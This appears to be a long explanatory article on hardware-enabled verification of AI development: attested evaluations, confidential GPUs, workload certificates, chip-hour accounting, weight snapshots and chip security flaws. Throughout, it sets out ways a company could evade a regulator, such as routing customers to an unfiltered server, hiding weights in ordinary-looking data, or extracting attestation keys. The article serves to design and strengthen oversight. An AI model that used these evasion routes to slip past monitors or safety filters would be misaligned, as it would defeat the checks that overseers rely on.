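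Microsoft offers a service closer to what a regulator needs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes Azure's Confidential AI Inferencing service, which publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). An outsider can check a server's attestation against that policy.

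### Evaluating a model without revealing it

A regulator can match the hash of a running model to the hash of a tested one, but it also needs to know that the test took place and how the model scored. The developer won't hand over its weights, and the testers may not want to share their questions, since the developer could use them to train the model to pass.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) solves this by putting both secrets in an enclave. The enclave creates a fresh encryption key and attests to it. The company encrypts its model to that key, and the auditor does the same with its test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and signs the result together with the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The signed record goes into a public log. When the model later answers a user, the server can attach an attestation that links the prompt and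 the answer to the audited model and its score.

The researchers tested the protocol with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These enclaves have no GPU and limited memory, so the researchers had to quantise the model, storing each weight in four bits instead of 16. The quantised model scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 58.9 per cent for the 16-bit version on a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, against 202 on the GPU. Per token, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as a CPU without one, and the CPU cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, so running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as ordinary GPU inference. Most of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU rather than from attestation.

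The gap in the scores matters more than the cost. Schnabl and colleagues would let a company audit the quantised model and deploy the full one, with an attestation linking the two. But the seven-point difference in their test scores is a reason to doubt that safety results from the quantised model apply to the full one.

*PAL\*M* avoids the problem by using a GPU. It hashes the model, the test data and the score, and puts the hashes in a report alongside the GPU's attestation. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) tested it with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini in an Intel confidential virtual machine with one H100.

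Large datasets are awkward to hash because they stay on a disk that the company controls. The company could show one version when the system takes the hash and substitute another when the model reads it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. Programs often read records in random order, so it uses a hash that doesn't depend on the order:

$$H(D) = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

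Here $d_i$ is record number $i$, $h$ turns the record and its number into a large integer, and $q$ is a 2048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so $h$ includes the record's number to expose a company that swaps two records.

For Llama, an MMLU evaluation took 7.93 minutes instead of 7.73 when the test data fitted in protected memory, and 8.78 instead of 7.80 when they stayed on disk. Proving a single short exchange added proportionally far more time. It took 43 seconds instead of 15, and nearly all the extra time went to hashing the 15-gigabyte model. Over a session of 50 prompts, the time rose only from 227 to 256 seconds. A commercial server could presumably hash its weights once, when it loads them, and spread that time over many more prompts. The baseline in all these comparisons is a machine already in confidential mode, so the figures exclude the overhead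 of that mode.

### What confidential mode costs

Early measurements on single GPUs showed only a small slowdown from confidential mode. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that an H100 lost 4 to 8 per cent of its throughput, and less as the batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but moving data in and out takes longer, so the loss shrinks when the GPU does more calculation per transfer.

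Asad and Grunseid measured up to eight B200s in one server with confidential mode on and off, changing nothing else. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so independent replication would be useful. The rows below use different models and settings, so each figure compares a workload in confidential mode only with the same workload outside it.

| Workload on B200s | Loss in confidential mode |
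|---|---|
| Inference, one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Inference, one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Inference, four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Inference, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference, eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% |
| Training, eight GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 10–13% |

The large loss in the first row is mostly a software problem. Sending one kernel to the GPU takes 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45, because the command travels over an encrypted channel. Software that sends each kernel separately incurs this delay every time. In a synthetic test with about 181 kernels per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. When the software bundled the kernels, the factor fell to 1.04. The unmodified software also made the GPU wait while the CPU decrypted each new token, whereas the adapted version decrypts tokens in the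 background.

With several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink traffic between them slows the work, and better software cannot remove the delay. Training slows the most because the GPUs have to exchange results constantly. With 8-bit arithmetic, the calculations finish sooner but the traffic doesn't shrink to match, and encryption made each training step take 24 per cent longer.

All of this happened inside one server, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands. Between servers, a network card normally reads a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode on this hardware blocks that. Data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU, with encryption along the way. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown, but the path between CPU and GPU was about 15 times slower in confidential mode, so the slowdown could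 be severe for training. They expect TDISP, a standard for connecting devices securely, to restore direct access once both the GPU and the network card support it.

Attestation is also limited to a single server. Each server produces its own report, so the software on every server would have to check the others before sharing a job with them. Chantasantitam and colleagues think their method could extend to training on many machines, but they leave combining and checking those proofs to future research.

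### A server with a safety filter

Suppose the company from the earlier example wants to show the regulator that one of its servers, with eight B200s, checks every prompt with a safety filter. The filter is a small model that blocks requests for help with, say, making a weapon.

The company publishes the source code of the virtual machine image and the inference engine, along with the code that calls the filter. It keeps the weights of the main model and the filter model secret. The regulator reads the code, sees that no prompt can reach the main model without passing through the filter, and compiles the code to get the reference values. An attested evaluation has already linked the hash of the main model's weights to its safety score, and a similar evaluation has linked the hash of the filter's weights to the share of dangerous prompts it catches.

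When the server starts, its boot program checks the eight GPUs. The engine then hashes both sets of weights, the system prompt and the filter's settings, including the threshold for blocking a prompt. It adds these hashes and a public key to the report. The corresponding private key exists only inside the virtual machine. The regulator sends a nonce, receives the composite report and finds that everything matches.

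If the hardware is sound, the regulator now knows that this virtual machine started with the published code and loaded the two tested models. Anyone who encrypts a prompt to the key in the report can be confident that the prompt goes to this machine and through the filter. The company could also attest to every answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signed record that ties an output to the model, the inputs and the system prompt, and discloses only hashes of whichever of these are private. If the record also included the filter's result, a user who received a dangerous answer could prove that the filter had let it through.

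The regulator doesn't know whether the filter will stop an attack that the evaluation didn't include. The launch measurements also wouldn't reveal a break-in that happened after the server started.

The report doesn't cover any other machine either, so the company could send its favoured customers to a second server with the same model and no filter. Customers whose apps check the attestation would notice, but favoured customers have no reason to complain. Commercial services have a partial defence against this. The owner of a model can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a server that passes attestation, so a cloud operator can't load them anywhere else. That doesn't help here because the company owns the weights, and it can load its unencrypted copy on any server.

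## Certificates for training runs, models and total compute

A workload certificate would cover a whole job, not just a single server as an attestation does. When a training run ended, the chips that ran it would sign a record of the code, the data, the finished model and the amount of computation. If the company could neither falsify nor withhold these records, the regulator could add up the computation they list and compare the total with what 10,000 GPUs can do.

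Most of this exists only as a design. Baker and colleagues mention a limited open-source version and sketch the full procedure themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that different claims need different mechanisms. A chip needs a secure meter to certify how much it computed. Certifying what sort of job it ran requires a reliable way to distinguish training, inference and ordinary scientific computing. The most demanding claims concern the content of the job, such as whether the training data included material on building weapons.

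A full certificate for one training run might contain:

- hashes of the code and the training data
- hashes of the weights at the start and at the end
- the identities of the chips and the number of chip-hours they spent
- the result of each required test
- a serial number and a signature

The regulator could use the two hashes of the weights to link certificates. If one run ends with the weights that another starts from, the two are one longer run, and their computation should be added together.

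### From declaration to signature

Baker and colleagues' procedure requires secure boot that nobody can disable without leaving traces, on both the accelerators and the CPUs. The verifier can then rely on the firmware and operating system, which would have access to the kernels and memory that the GPU's attestation doesn't cover today.

1. **The company declares the job.** When it loads a job, it attaches a note in a fixed format. The note gives the type of job (training or inference) and the memory locations or data packets that will hold the weights, the training data or the users' prompts. The company doesn't have to declare the code separately because it loads the code onto the CPUs anyway.
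2. **The system software checks the declaration** against the code and against what happens as the code runs. If the declared weights never change during a supposed training run, for example, the declaration is false.
3. **The system software tests the model, data and code for the properties that the rules require.** It might confirm the result of a safety evaluation or search the training data for prohibited biological sequences.
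4. **The system software signs the result.**

The second and third steps can happen immediately or later. The system software could do the checks itself, but then the company might be able to study and prepare for them. The verifier could instead run its own tests under confidential computing, which would hide the tests' details from the company. Or the system software could log the relevant data and sign the log, leaving the tests for later. Somebody would then have to store a great deal of data, but Baker and colleagues suggest that stored records could deter a company from a violation that takes a long time, since a trick that passes today's tests might fail better ones in a few years.

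### Disguised models and data

The second step is the hardest because the company writes both the declaration and the code. It could declare an approved model at one memory address and leave it unused while the code used a different model at another. Or it could submit "training" code that copies finished weights from the training data into place, so the certificate describes a training run that never happened.

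Baker and colleagues want evidence about the cluster's internal activity, because the simpler approach of monitoring only the data that enter and leave could miss forbidden training. A company whose cluster officially runs a chatbot could bring in a forbidden model's weights encoded in a batch of users' documents, train the model further, and send the new weights out encoded in ordinary-looking answers. The training data might never cross the boundary, because another model inside the cluster could generate them.

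The real weights are harder to hide inside the cluster because the chips have to calculate with them. During training, chips that share a model repeatedly combine their results in an operation called all-reduce, which involves the weights. System software could look for numbers that move in this way and compare their location with the declared location of the weights.

The verifier can also require the code to have a certain structure. Nearly all training uses some form of gradient descent, in which the computer measures the model's error on a batch of data and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Baker and colleagues write this as

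$$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i), \qquad g_i = \nabla_W L\big(f_{W_i}(X_i)\big)$$

Here $W_i$ stands for the weights after $i$ steps, $X_i$ for the batch of data, $f$ for the model and $L$ for the measure of error. The gradient $g_i$ shows how the error changes as each weight changes, and the rule $u$ turns the gradients so far into an adjustment to the weights.

The company would have to submit $f$, $L$, the gradient calculation and $u$ as separate functions. The verifier would isolate each function from the others when re-running parts of the job. The rule $u$ would see only gradients, so it couldn't copy weights straight out of the data. The verifier could also limit $u$ to, say, 10,000 characters of Python. It could replace the company's gradient calculation with one it knows to be correct and compare the results. Any trick would then have to be in the model or the error measure,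 so the verifier could concentrate its search there.

The data need checks of their own, and Baker and colleagues list several, each with gaps:

- **Statistics.** Encrypted weights hidden in English text would probably upset the usual frequencies of words and letters. But "usual" is hard to define when companies train on many languages and on text that other models wrote.
- **Origin.** The company could show where a random sample of its data came from, such as a position in a large public dataset. However, an accomplice may have planted a hidden message in that dataset. The verifier could insist on old datasets to make this impractically slow, but the resulting models would be worse.
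- **Inspection by AI.** A capable model could read the code and data and look for anything odd. A model that already exists could also try to predict the data, and a poor score would suggest that they differ from normal training data.

In large clusters, developers may split a model into successive stages on different GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues note that only some of those GPUs then handle the input data. No single chip can therefore attest to both the data and the whole model.

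Nobody has shown how to recognise the real model and data when the prover is trying to hide them. Baker and colleagues listed this as an open problem in July 2025, even assuming that the verifier could already trust the system software. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states introduced them today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their forecast doesn't depend on certificates from the accelerators alone. One scheme they describe would add special verification hardware to data centres and build a separate data centre that all parties have checked.

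Data-centre GPUs also run jobs that have nothing to do with AI, such as climate models and other simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company could move these jobs to other kinds of chip, or that the verifier could develop a separate check for each type of simulation. The verifier could also try to recognise AI jobs by their pattern of activity. O'Gara and colleagues say that frontier training is distinctive in the number of accelerators it uses, their steady high load and the way they communicate. A company could add pointless calculations to obscure this pattern.

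### Finding missing certificates

Even if every certificate were accurate, the company could delete an embarrassing one. Baker and colleagues describe several defences, which a verifier could combine.

The simplest way to detect missing certificates is a counter on the chip that only goes up. The chip adds one whenever it starts a certificate, so unfinished jobs count too. If a GPU's counter read 1,204 at the start of March and 1,251 at the end, the company has to produce 47 certificates for that GPU. The regulator sends a nonce with its request for the reading. Engineers could build the counter from fuses, with enough of them that it never runs out, because a counter that returned to zero would hide everything before that point.

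A chip with more secure storage could keep the certificates themselves. The company could not then lose them, and the regulator would read them from the chip, along with a signature from the system software.

Ordinary memory is cheaper and larger, but it loses its contents when the power goes off. The chip could keep certificates there if it also proved that it had never lost power. The system software could show this by recording how long the chip has been running. Alternatively, the regulator could give the chip an encrypted password when it starts and ask for it back later. If the chip can't return the password, it has restarted, and its certificates may be lost. The restart might have an innocent cause, such as a power cut, so the regulator would need a procedure for planned and unplanned restarts.

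If system software controls the counter, an operator who can restart the chip with different firmware could run a secret job and then restore the approved version without advancing the counter. Baker and colleagues suggest a second counter in the hardware that advances with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. Another option is for chips to lose performance unless they receive confirmation that their certificates have arrived.

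### Counting chip-hours

In compute accounting, each certificate includes the amount of computation behind it, and the verifier checks whether these amounts add up to what the cluster could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim as showing that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

In 30 days, the company's 10,000 GPUs have

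$$10{,}000 \times 30 \times 24 = 7.2 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

Suppose the company hands over certificates for 6.9 million. That is nearly 96 per cent of the total, but 300,000 chip-hours are missing. If each GPU can do $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the missing time is enough for

$$300{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

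How much this gap matters depends on the limit. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives estimates for three well-known language models from 2020 to 2022. The table compares them with the gap and adds the reporting threshold from a 2023 US executive order, which O'Gara and colleagues cite.

| Training run or threshold | Operations | Time needed if the same gap recurred every month |
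|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ | 22 days |
| Chinchilla | $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ | 40 days |
| PaLM | $2.56 \times 10^{24}$ | 6 months |
| US reporting threshold of 2023 | $10^{26}$ | 19 years |

So the missing hours would easily be enough to train a model the size of GPT-3, but a company using those hours alone would need nearly two decades to reach the executive order's threshold. A regulator that cares only about the largest runs can tolerate a gap of this size. But the company would reach the treaty threshold mentioned earlier, $10^{24}$ operations, in about ten weeks. To rule out one hidden job of that size in a year, the certificates would have to account for all but 0.8 per cent of the cluster's time. Broken and idle chips could easily take up more than that, so the company would need to prove that they were broken or idle.

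The figure of $4 \times 10^{14}$ is also an assumption. Shavit puts the peak speed of an H100 at about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so the example assumes that the hidden job runs at 40 per cent of that speed. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly reaches around 50 per cent, and a cautious verifier would assume a high percentage. At full speed, the same 300,000 hours would allow $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations and cross the treaty threshold in one month.

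A gap can also be hidden inside the certified hours. Suppose one certificate covers a declared training run that took a million chip-hours. The regulator calculates from the model's size and the amount of data that the run needed $10^{24}$ operations, which should have taken about 694,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed above. The other 306,000 might be due to poor engineering, or the declared program might contain a second job. Baker and colleagues say that jobs use anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of a chip's capacity, so slowness alone isn't proof of cheating. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart warn that the argument from leftover chip-hours is hard to make.

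A meter on the chip could measure the work more directly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting clock cycles or a similar indicator and signing the count with a key inside the chip. If the chip recorded only hours, the company could run it faster than its rated speed (overclocking) and get extra computation that the records don't show. Current hardware is of limited use for this because NVIDIA turns off the H100's performance counters in full confidential mode. Even perfect accounting would miss any chips that the regulator doesn't know about.

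### Clusters with chips that don't report

Suppose the company disables the reporting software on 400 of its GPUs and connects them to the others. The 9,600 compliant GPUs keep issuing certificates, but some of them may be exchanging data with the 400 and doing part of a job that no certificate fully describes. A compromised CPU could create a similar gap by sending a compliant GPU instructions that don't appear in any log.

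As a remedy, Baker and colleagues propose that the chips check one another. Before a chip joins a job, it must present a certificate, signed by the verifier, showing that it runs the required software. The CPU that coordinates the job could also list every chip's identity in the workload certificate, so that the regulator would notice an extra or missing chip. To prevent the company from swapping a chip after the first check, the chips could encrypt their traffic with keys that only the checked chips hold, or challenge one another at random times.

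Encryption between chips is the stronger of these two safeguards, according to O'Gara and colleagues, and Blackwell GPUs already support it within a server. But someone must decide which chips get keys, and that is difficult in a large cluster. A server's CPU can detect its own connections but not the layout of the whole network, and a switch has information only about the devices attached to it. GPUs also fail regularly, so the list of permitted chips has to change without letting the company add its own.

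A company could also evade the checks by presenting one large training run as several smaller ones. In a common form of training, several groups of chips each process different data and share only their averaged gradients. The company could report each group as a separate cluster running its own job. It would then need to compromise only the few devices that pass the averages between groups, while every other chip reported accurately. Cheating would be much harder under a scheme that forced the company to break into every chip.

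The groups could be in different buildings. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to break an agreement would spread its training over many sites, perhaps with around 5,000 chips in each, because a few very large data centres would attract attention. A verifier would have to collect certificates from fairly small sites and look for connections between them.

### Weight snapshots and random inspections

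Shavit had proposed a more modest on-chip record in 2023. The chip's firmware would occasionally save a copy of the weights in its memory, rather than certify every job. Large models don't fit on one chip, so each copy would contain only a fragment of the model. Shavit argues that a fragment is enough to identify a training run, because it contains millions or billions of numbers and a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

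The firmware would take these snapshots at random moments, because a company that knew the schedule could replace the real weights with harmless ones just before each snapshot. For each snapshot, the firmware briefly stops the chip, hashes the weights and sends a full copy of them to the company's own storage. The hash stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and it can't resume work until the server confirms receipt. The chips in a training run work in step, so the whole run may have to wait for one snapshot. Shavit would therefore take snapshots as rarely as possible.

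Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips, or have the company send the chips to a neutral site. They would compare the serial numbers with the register, read the saved hashes and look for signs of tampering. A skilled attacker with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation, but most such attacks leave damage, so Shavit wants physical inspections.

The required sample is surprisingly small. Suppose $n$ of the company's $C$ chips worked on a hidden job for $T$ days, and each chip saves $f$ snapshots a day on average. To find at least one incriminating snapshot with probability $p$ in a single round of inspections, the verifier has to inspect $s$ chips, where

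$$s \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\left(1-\frac{n}{C}\left(1-e^{-fT}\right)\right)}$$

The fraction $n/C$ is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part, and $1-e^{-fT}$ is the chance that a chip that took part saved at least one snapshot. In the accounting example, the 300,000 missing chip-hours equal 417 GPUs working all month. If each GPU saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those 417 will have at least one. A GPU picked at random from the 10,000 therefore has a 4 per cent chance of holding an incriminating snapshot, and 57 inspections give the regulator a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such GPU.

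The company can't do much to lower its chance of being caught. If it used 42 GPUs for ten months, the regulator would be less likely to find one in any given month but would have ten rounds of inspections, so the chance of detection would still be about 90 per cent. Shavit calculates that stretching a run out reduces the chance by less than 5 per cent. Spreading the job over more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because more chips hold the same total number of snapshots.

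A snapshot taken early in a run shows only that a small job took place, so Shavit's method guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold. A verifier could compensate by halving the threshold.

Several companies could also pool small shares of their chips, so an inspector would have to treat them all as one owner. Shavit estimated how many inspections this would require worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Detecting a run of about $10^{25}$ operations within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 active inspectors in 2021. The estimate is probably too low now, because the number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of chips. NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre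 GPUs in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite.

A snapshot is useful only if the verifier can find out which training run it came from. For each run, the company would keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in the order it was used, and regular copies of the full weights. The company would have to produce a matching transcript for every snapshot inspectors find, and the verifier would test that transcript by re-running parts of the training.

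To prevent a company from faking the transcript, Shavit suggests that the chip could record a hash of the settings and data before training starts. At that point the company can't know when the snapshots will come or what the weights will be, so it can't prepare a false transcript to fit them. But this doesn't work well for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data, because the data don't exist at the start.

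Another trick is to report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights. The verifier could require every run to start from random weights, generated by a known method from a short number called a seed, and could check this afterwards.

A company could still disguise training from firmware that takes snapshots of the weights, because the firmware has to locate the weights in memory and different programs put them in different places. Shavit's less strict solution is to save the compiled code along with the regions that the company says contain weights, so that an analyst can check the claim later. The stricter one is to let chips run only code approved by a server that the verifier trusts. In 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell neural network training from other heavy computing, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt. The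 system could then prove only that no forbidden training took place on the monitored chips.

### Keeping trade secrets out of the results

The snapshots and transcripts would contain a company's most valuable secrets, so the regulator should not receive them. In Shavit's design, the regulator first gets only their hashes, which it uses to choose which parts of a training run to examine. The company then loads the files for those parts onto a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have secured and disconnected from the outside world. The cluster hashes the files to check that they are the ones the company committed to, runs the regulator's tests, and releases only "passed" or "failed".

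That answer is a single bit. A thousand such answers total 125 bytes, while a small model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bytes, so the regulator couldn't reconstruct the model from the answers even if it designed its tests for that purpose. But the regulator also can't tell why a test failed. The cause could be fraud or a corrupted file, for example, so Shavit treats a failure as grounds for an investigation.

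A one-bit answer can still reveal a secret if the question is precise enough. A competitor might pay to learn whether the company trained on a particular dataset, for example. The company would therefore like to read the tests in advance, but the testers want to keep their questions secret. Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which both sides approve the program that runs the tests but the company never sees the questions. The program could, for instance, let the regulator's tests query the model but block them from reading its individual weights.

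## Security weaknesses and what chipmakers could change

Every certificate in these proposals depends on a chip that keeps its key secret and runs only approved firmware. Chipmakers built those protections for the cloud. Gloria Z explains that the typical attacker there fully controls the operating system and wants to read a customer's protected memory. A rogue employee in the data centre might try a physical attack, but the cloud company can discourage that with cameras and locked cages.

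In the regulator's case, the company under suspicion controls the building, the server cages, the cameras, the staff and all 10,000 GPUs. It can take a chip to a laboratory and spend months trying to break its security. If it ruins a few dozen chips, it can report them as faulty, and it can buy more of the same model to practise on.

### Who might attack a chip

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides attackers into three groups.

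- **Commercial companies** would mostly look for flaws in software and firmware, or arrange their work so that it looks permitted. Secure boot and signed firmware can stop much of this if the producer implements them properly.
- **Well-resourced non-state groups** could also attack a limited number of chips physically. They might use commercial tools to infer a key from a chip's power use, or to disturb its power supply so that a security check fails.
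- **States** have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and alter its circuits. They may also be able to put pressure on a chip producer, which could then build in a weakness.

An attacker's willingness to be caught matters as much as its skill. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who break the rules openly. A company under domestic regulation is a covert adversary and has to involve few people, because any employee might talk. Even so, dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig the company's cars to pass emissions tests. A state secretly violating a treaty could use hundreds of specialists, and one that has openly left the treaty could use thousands.

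The number of chips an attacker has to break also depends on the attack. One compromised device may be enough to steal a model's weights, but the company would need 400 keys to forge reports for 400 GPUs, provided that the regulator checks each chip's identity. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. But a firmware flaw or a weakness introduced at the factory could let an attacker compromise all 10,000 at once.

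### Protections that have failed

The record of hardware security is mixed. Baker and colleagues list secure boot failures in Apple, NVIDIA and SpaceX products. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high security certification. By Intel's count, researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies in 2024.

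Several well-known attacks on Intel's enclaves used features that make processors faster or let owners adjust them. Foreshadow exploited the way a processor guesses which instructions it will need next, and Plundervolt exploited an interface for adjusting voltage. Software updates could deal with these flaws, but Gloria Z points out that some fixes would sacrifice valuable speed. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is very difficult to persuade manufacturers to accept slower chips for better security.

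Some products have become much harder to hack. In the early 2010s, people often bypassed secure boot on iPhones. Publicly known methods for doing this now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated the operating system for years.

Gloria Z argues that a large number of vulnerabilities doesn't show the whole approach is broken, since all complex systems have bugs. That is fair, but a regulator also has to worry about unpublished flaws, because a state that finds one has a strong reason to keep it secret.

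Physical attacks are the most serious problem for the regulator. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to extract keys that support CPU and GPU attestation. In a security notice about this research, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that such physical attacks are out of scope, which means that it doesn't promise protection against them. Petrie and Aarne write that NVIDIA made no claim to withstand sophisticated physical tampering either. A cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards can accept that risk, but the regulator can't, because the guards work for the company it regulates.

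### A separate module for security

In NVIDIA's GPUs, the GPU System Processor manages the chip's resources and helps secure it. Petrie and Aarne report that it can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. A processor that performs many functions needs a lot of code, and a flaw in any of it might expose a key or let an attacker falsify a measurement.

Many of the security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed recommended a hardware security module, a region of the chip used only for security. It would hold the identity key, measure the firmware and sign the reports. Other parts of the chip could request signatures from it but could never read the key. Because the module would be small, engineers could examine it much more thoroughly than a whole GPU.

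Baker and colleagues say that leading AI chips lack such a module. But in their reconstruction of the H100, Gu and colleagues found a Foundation Security Processor and a Secure Processor with narrower tasks. Outsiders can't tell how well NVIDIA has isolated these processors from the rest of the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA also appears to have formally verified the security logic on some of its small processors, which means proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. Such a proof is valuable, but it doesn't cover requirements missing from the specification, and it usually assumes that nobody is tampering with the circuits.

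A dedicated module can fail too. One of the experts said that security researchers had broken every such module they had got hold of.

The software that relies on the module also has to be secure. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues think the problem is more manageable than this suggests. An operating system built only for verification could leave out graphics and most drivers, and some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. The developers of seL4, an operating system from 2009, have also already used formal verification to prove that its code does what the specification requires.

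### Tying a GPU's report to one server

The CPU's and GPU's reports can come from different servers even if both answer the same nonce, so the verifier needs a cryptographic binding between them. When the virtual machine and the GPU open their encrypted session, each sees the same sequence of opening messages. Each could then calculate

$$b = H(\text{CPU identity} \,\|\, \text{GPU identity} \,\|\, \text{session messages} \,\|\, \text{nonce})$$

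and include $b$ in its signed report. The verifier would accept the pair only if the two values matched. A GPU in another server would have taken part in a different session, so its value would differ. The GPU's firmware would have to calculate $b$ itself, because a GPU that signed any value the driver supplied would prove nothing.

Binding prevents the company from mixing accurate reports, but it doesn't protect against stolen keys. Someone with a CPU's stolen key could open a session with a real GPU and sign a false description of the software connected to the GPU.

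Petrie and Aarne describe a similar scheme for whole clusters. The operator first declares which devices may send data to which others. Each device then encrypts its session key so that only its declared partners can read it. An attacker who breaks into one device could use the session keys it has received to forge traffic from its partners. To limit this, each sender could occasionally sign a hash of its recent traffic with its private key, which it never shares.

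### Protections that the owner cannot turn off

Many chips let their owner disable secure boot, and the H100's operator can switch off confidential mode. A cloud customer can check these settings before sending data, but a regulator needs to know what the chip did between checks.

One repair is to make secure boot permanent. Baker and colleagues think a firmware update could remove the option to disable it on existing chips, though they note that earlier attempts by other vendors had exploitable flaws. The chip would also need rollback protection, which means storing the lowest firmware version it will accept and refusing anything older. Otherwise, the company could reinstall an old version that still allowed secure boot to be disabled.

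The alternative is the hardware counter from the previous section, which lets the owner run any firmware but records how long the chip runs without approved firmware. On a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles a second, a 64-bit counter would take almost 300 years to return to zero, while a 32-bit counter would take about two seconds. If the counter had risen by $1.73 \times 10^{14}$ since the regulator's last visit, the chip would have run without approved firmware for 24 hours.

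Permanent secure boot works for chips that companies already own because it needs only new firmware, but it makes the owner dependent on whoever signs the updates. The counter leaves the owner freer, but it has to be built into the circuit, so only new chips would have it.

Until one of these exists, the regulator could send nonces at random times and demand an answer within seconds, too quickly for the company to restart the chip with approved firmware. The chips would need a live connection to the regulator, so this wouldn't work for clusters that the company has cut off from outside networks for security.

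### Flaws in read-only memory

Researchers have found a flaw in the read-only start-up code of Apple's chips that no update could remove. When a flaw like this is discovered, the producer can revoke the certificates of the affected chips. Revocation works well if an attacker has extracted the key from only one of a company's 10,000 GPUs, because the other 9,999 can still report. But if the flaw is in the design, all 10,000 have it, and revoking every certificate would protect the regulator from forged reports but leave it with no reports at all. Revocation also requires somebody to discover the problem, and a company that has extracted a key will keep quiet about it.

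Even a chip without mistakes can become obsolete. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that some chips have their cryptographic methods built into the hardware. If mathematicians or quantum computers break one of those methods, the owner has to replace the chip.

### Open designs and outside testing

Academic specialists told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it disclosed for 2024. That may reflect good internal work, but it may also mean that few outsiders were looking for them.

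Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. When Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025, NVIDIA said it had no such programme. Companies that did have one rarely offered more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s are worth $300 million, so a flaw that freed them from a regulator's rules could be worth far more to the company that owned them than a bounty would pay an honest researcher.

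A producer could raise the rewards and pay a red team, a group of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Baker and colleagues recommend building and piloting a verification system, then giving it to world-class attackers, perhaps through an international competition or intelligence agencies, before manufacturing it. Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, showed on a modest scale how a public contest can work when it challenged outsiders to break the security of its RP2350 chip and published the results.

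Outsiders can test a chip far more thoroughly if they can read its design. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for a root of trust. OpenTitan is an open-source security chip, and Caliptra is meant to be built into the large chips used in data centres. Ansari, Petrie and Aarne suggest them as a basis for a guarantee processor that would monitor an accelerator. A producer could also use one as the dedicated security module inside the accelerator.

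Both designs would need changes. Petrie and Aarne want secure boot with rollback protection, a good source of random numbers, defences against disturbances in the power supply, and enough protected storage for months of logs. They would also like signatures that a quantum computer couldn't forge, which the company zeroRISC has worked on for OpenTitan.

Manufacturers already sell products with open security hardware, though Gloria Z's example is a laptop, the Chromebook. An accelerator has many more processors that could bypass that hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier would have to confirm that the open root of trust really controls the chip, because it could be a decoy while closed circuits next to it make the real decisions.

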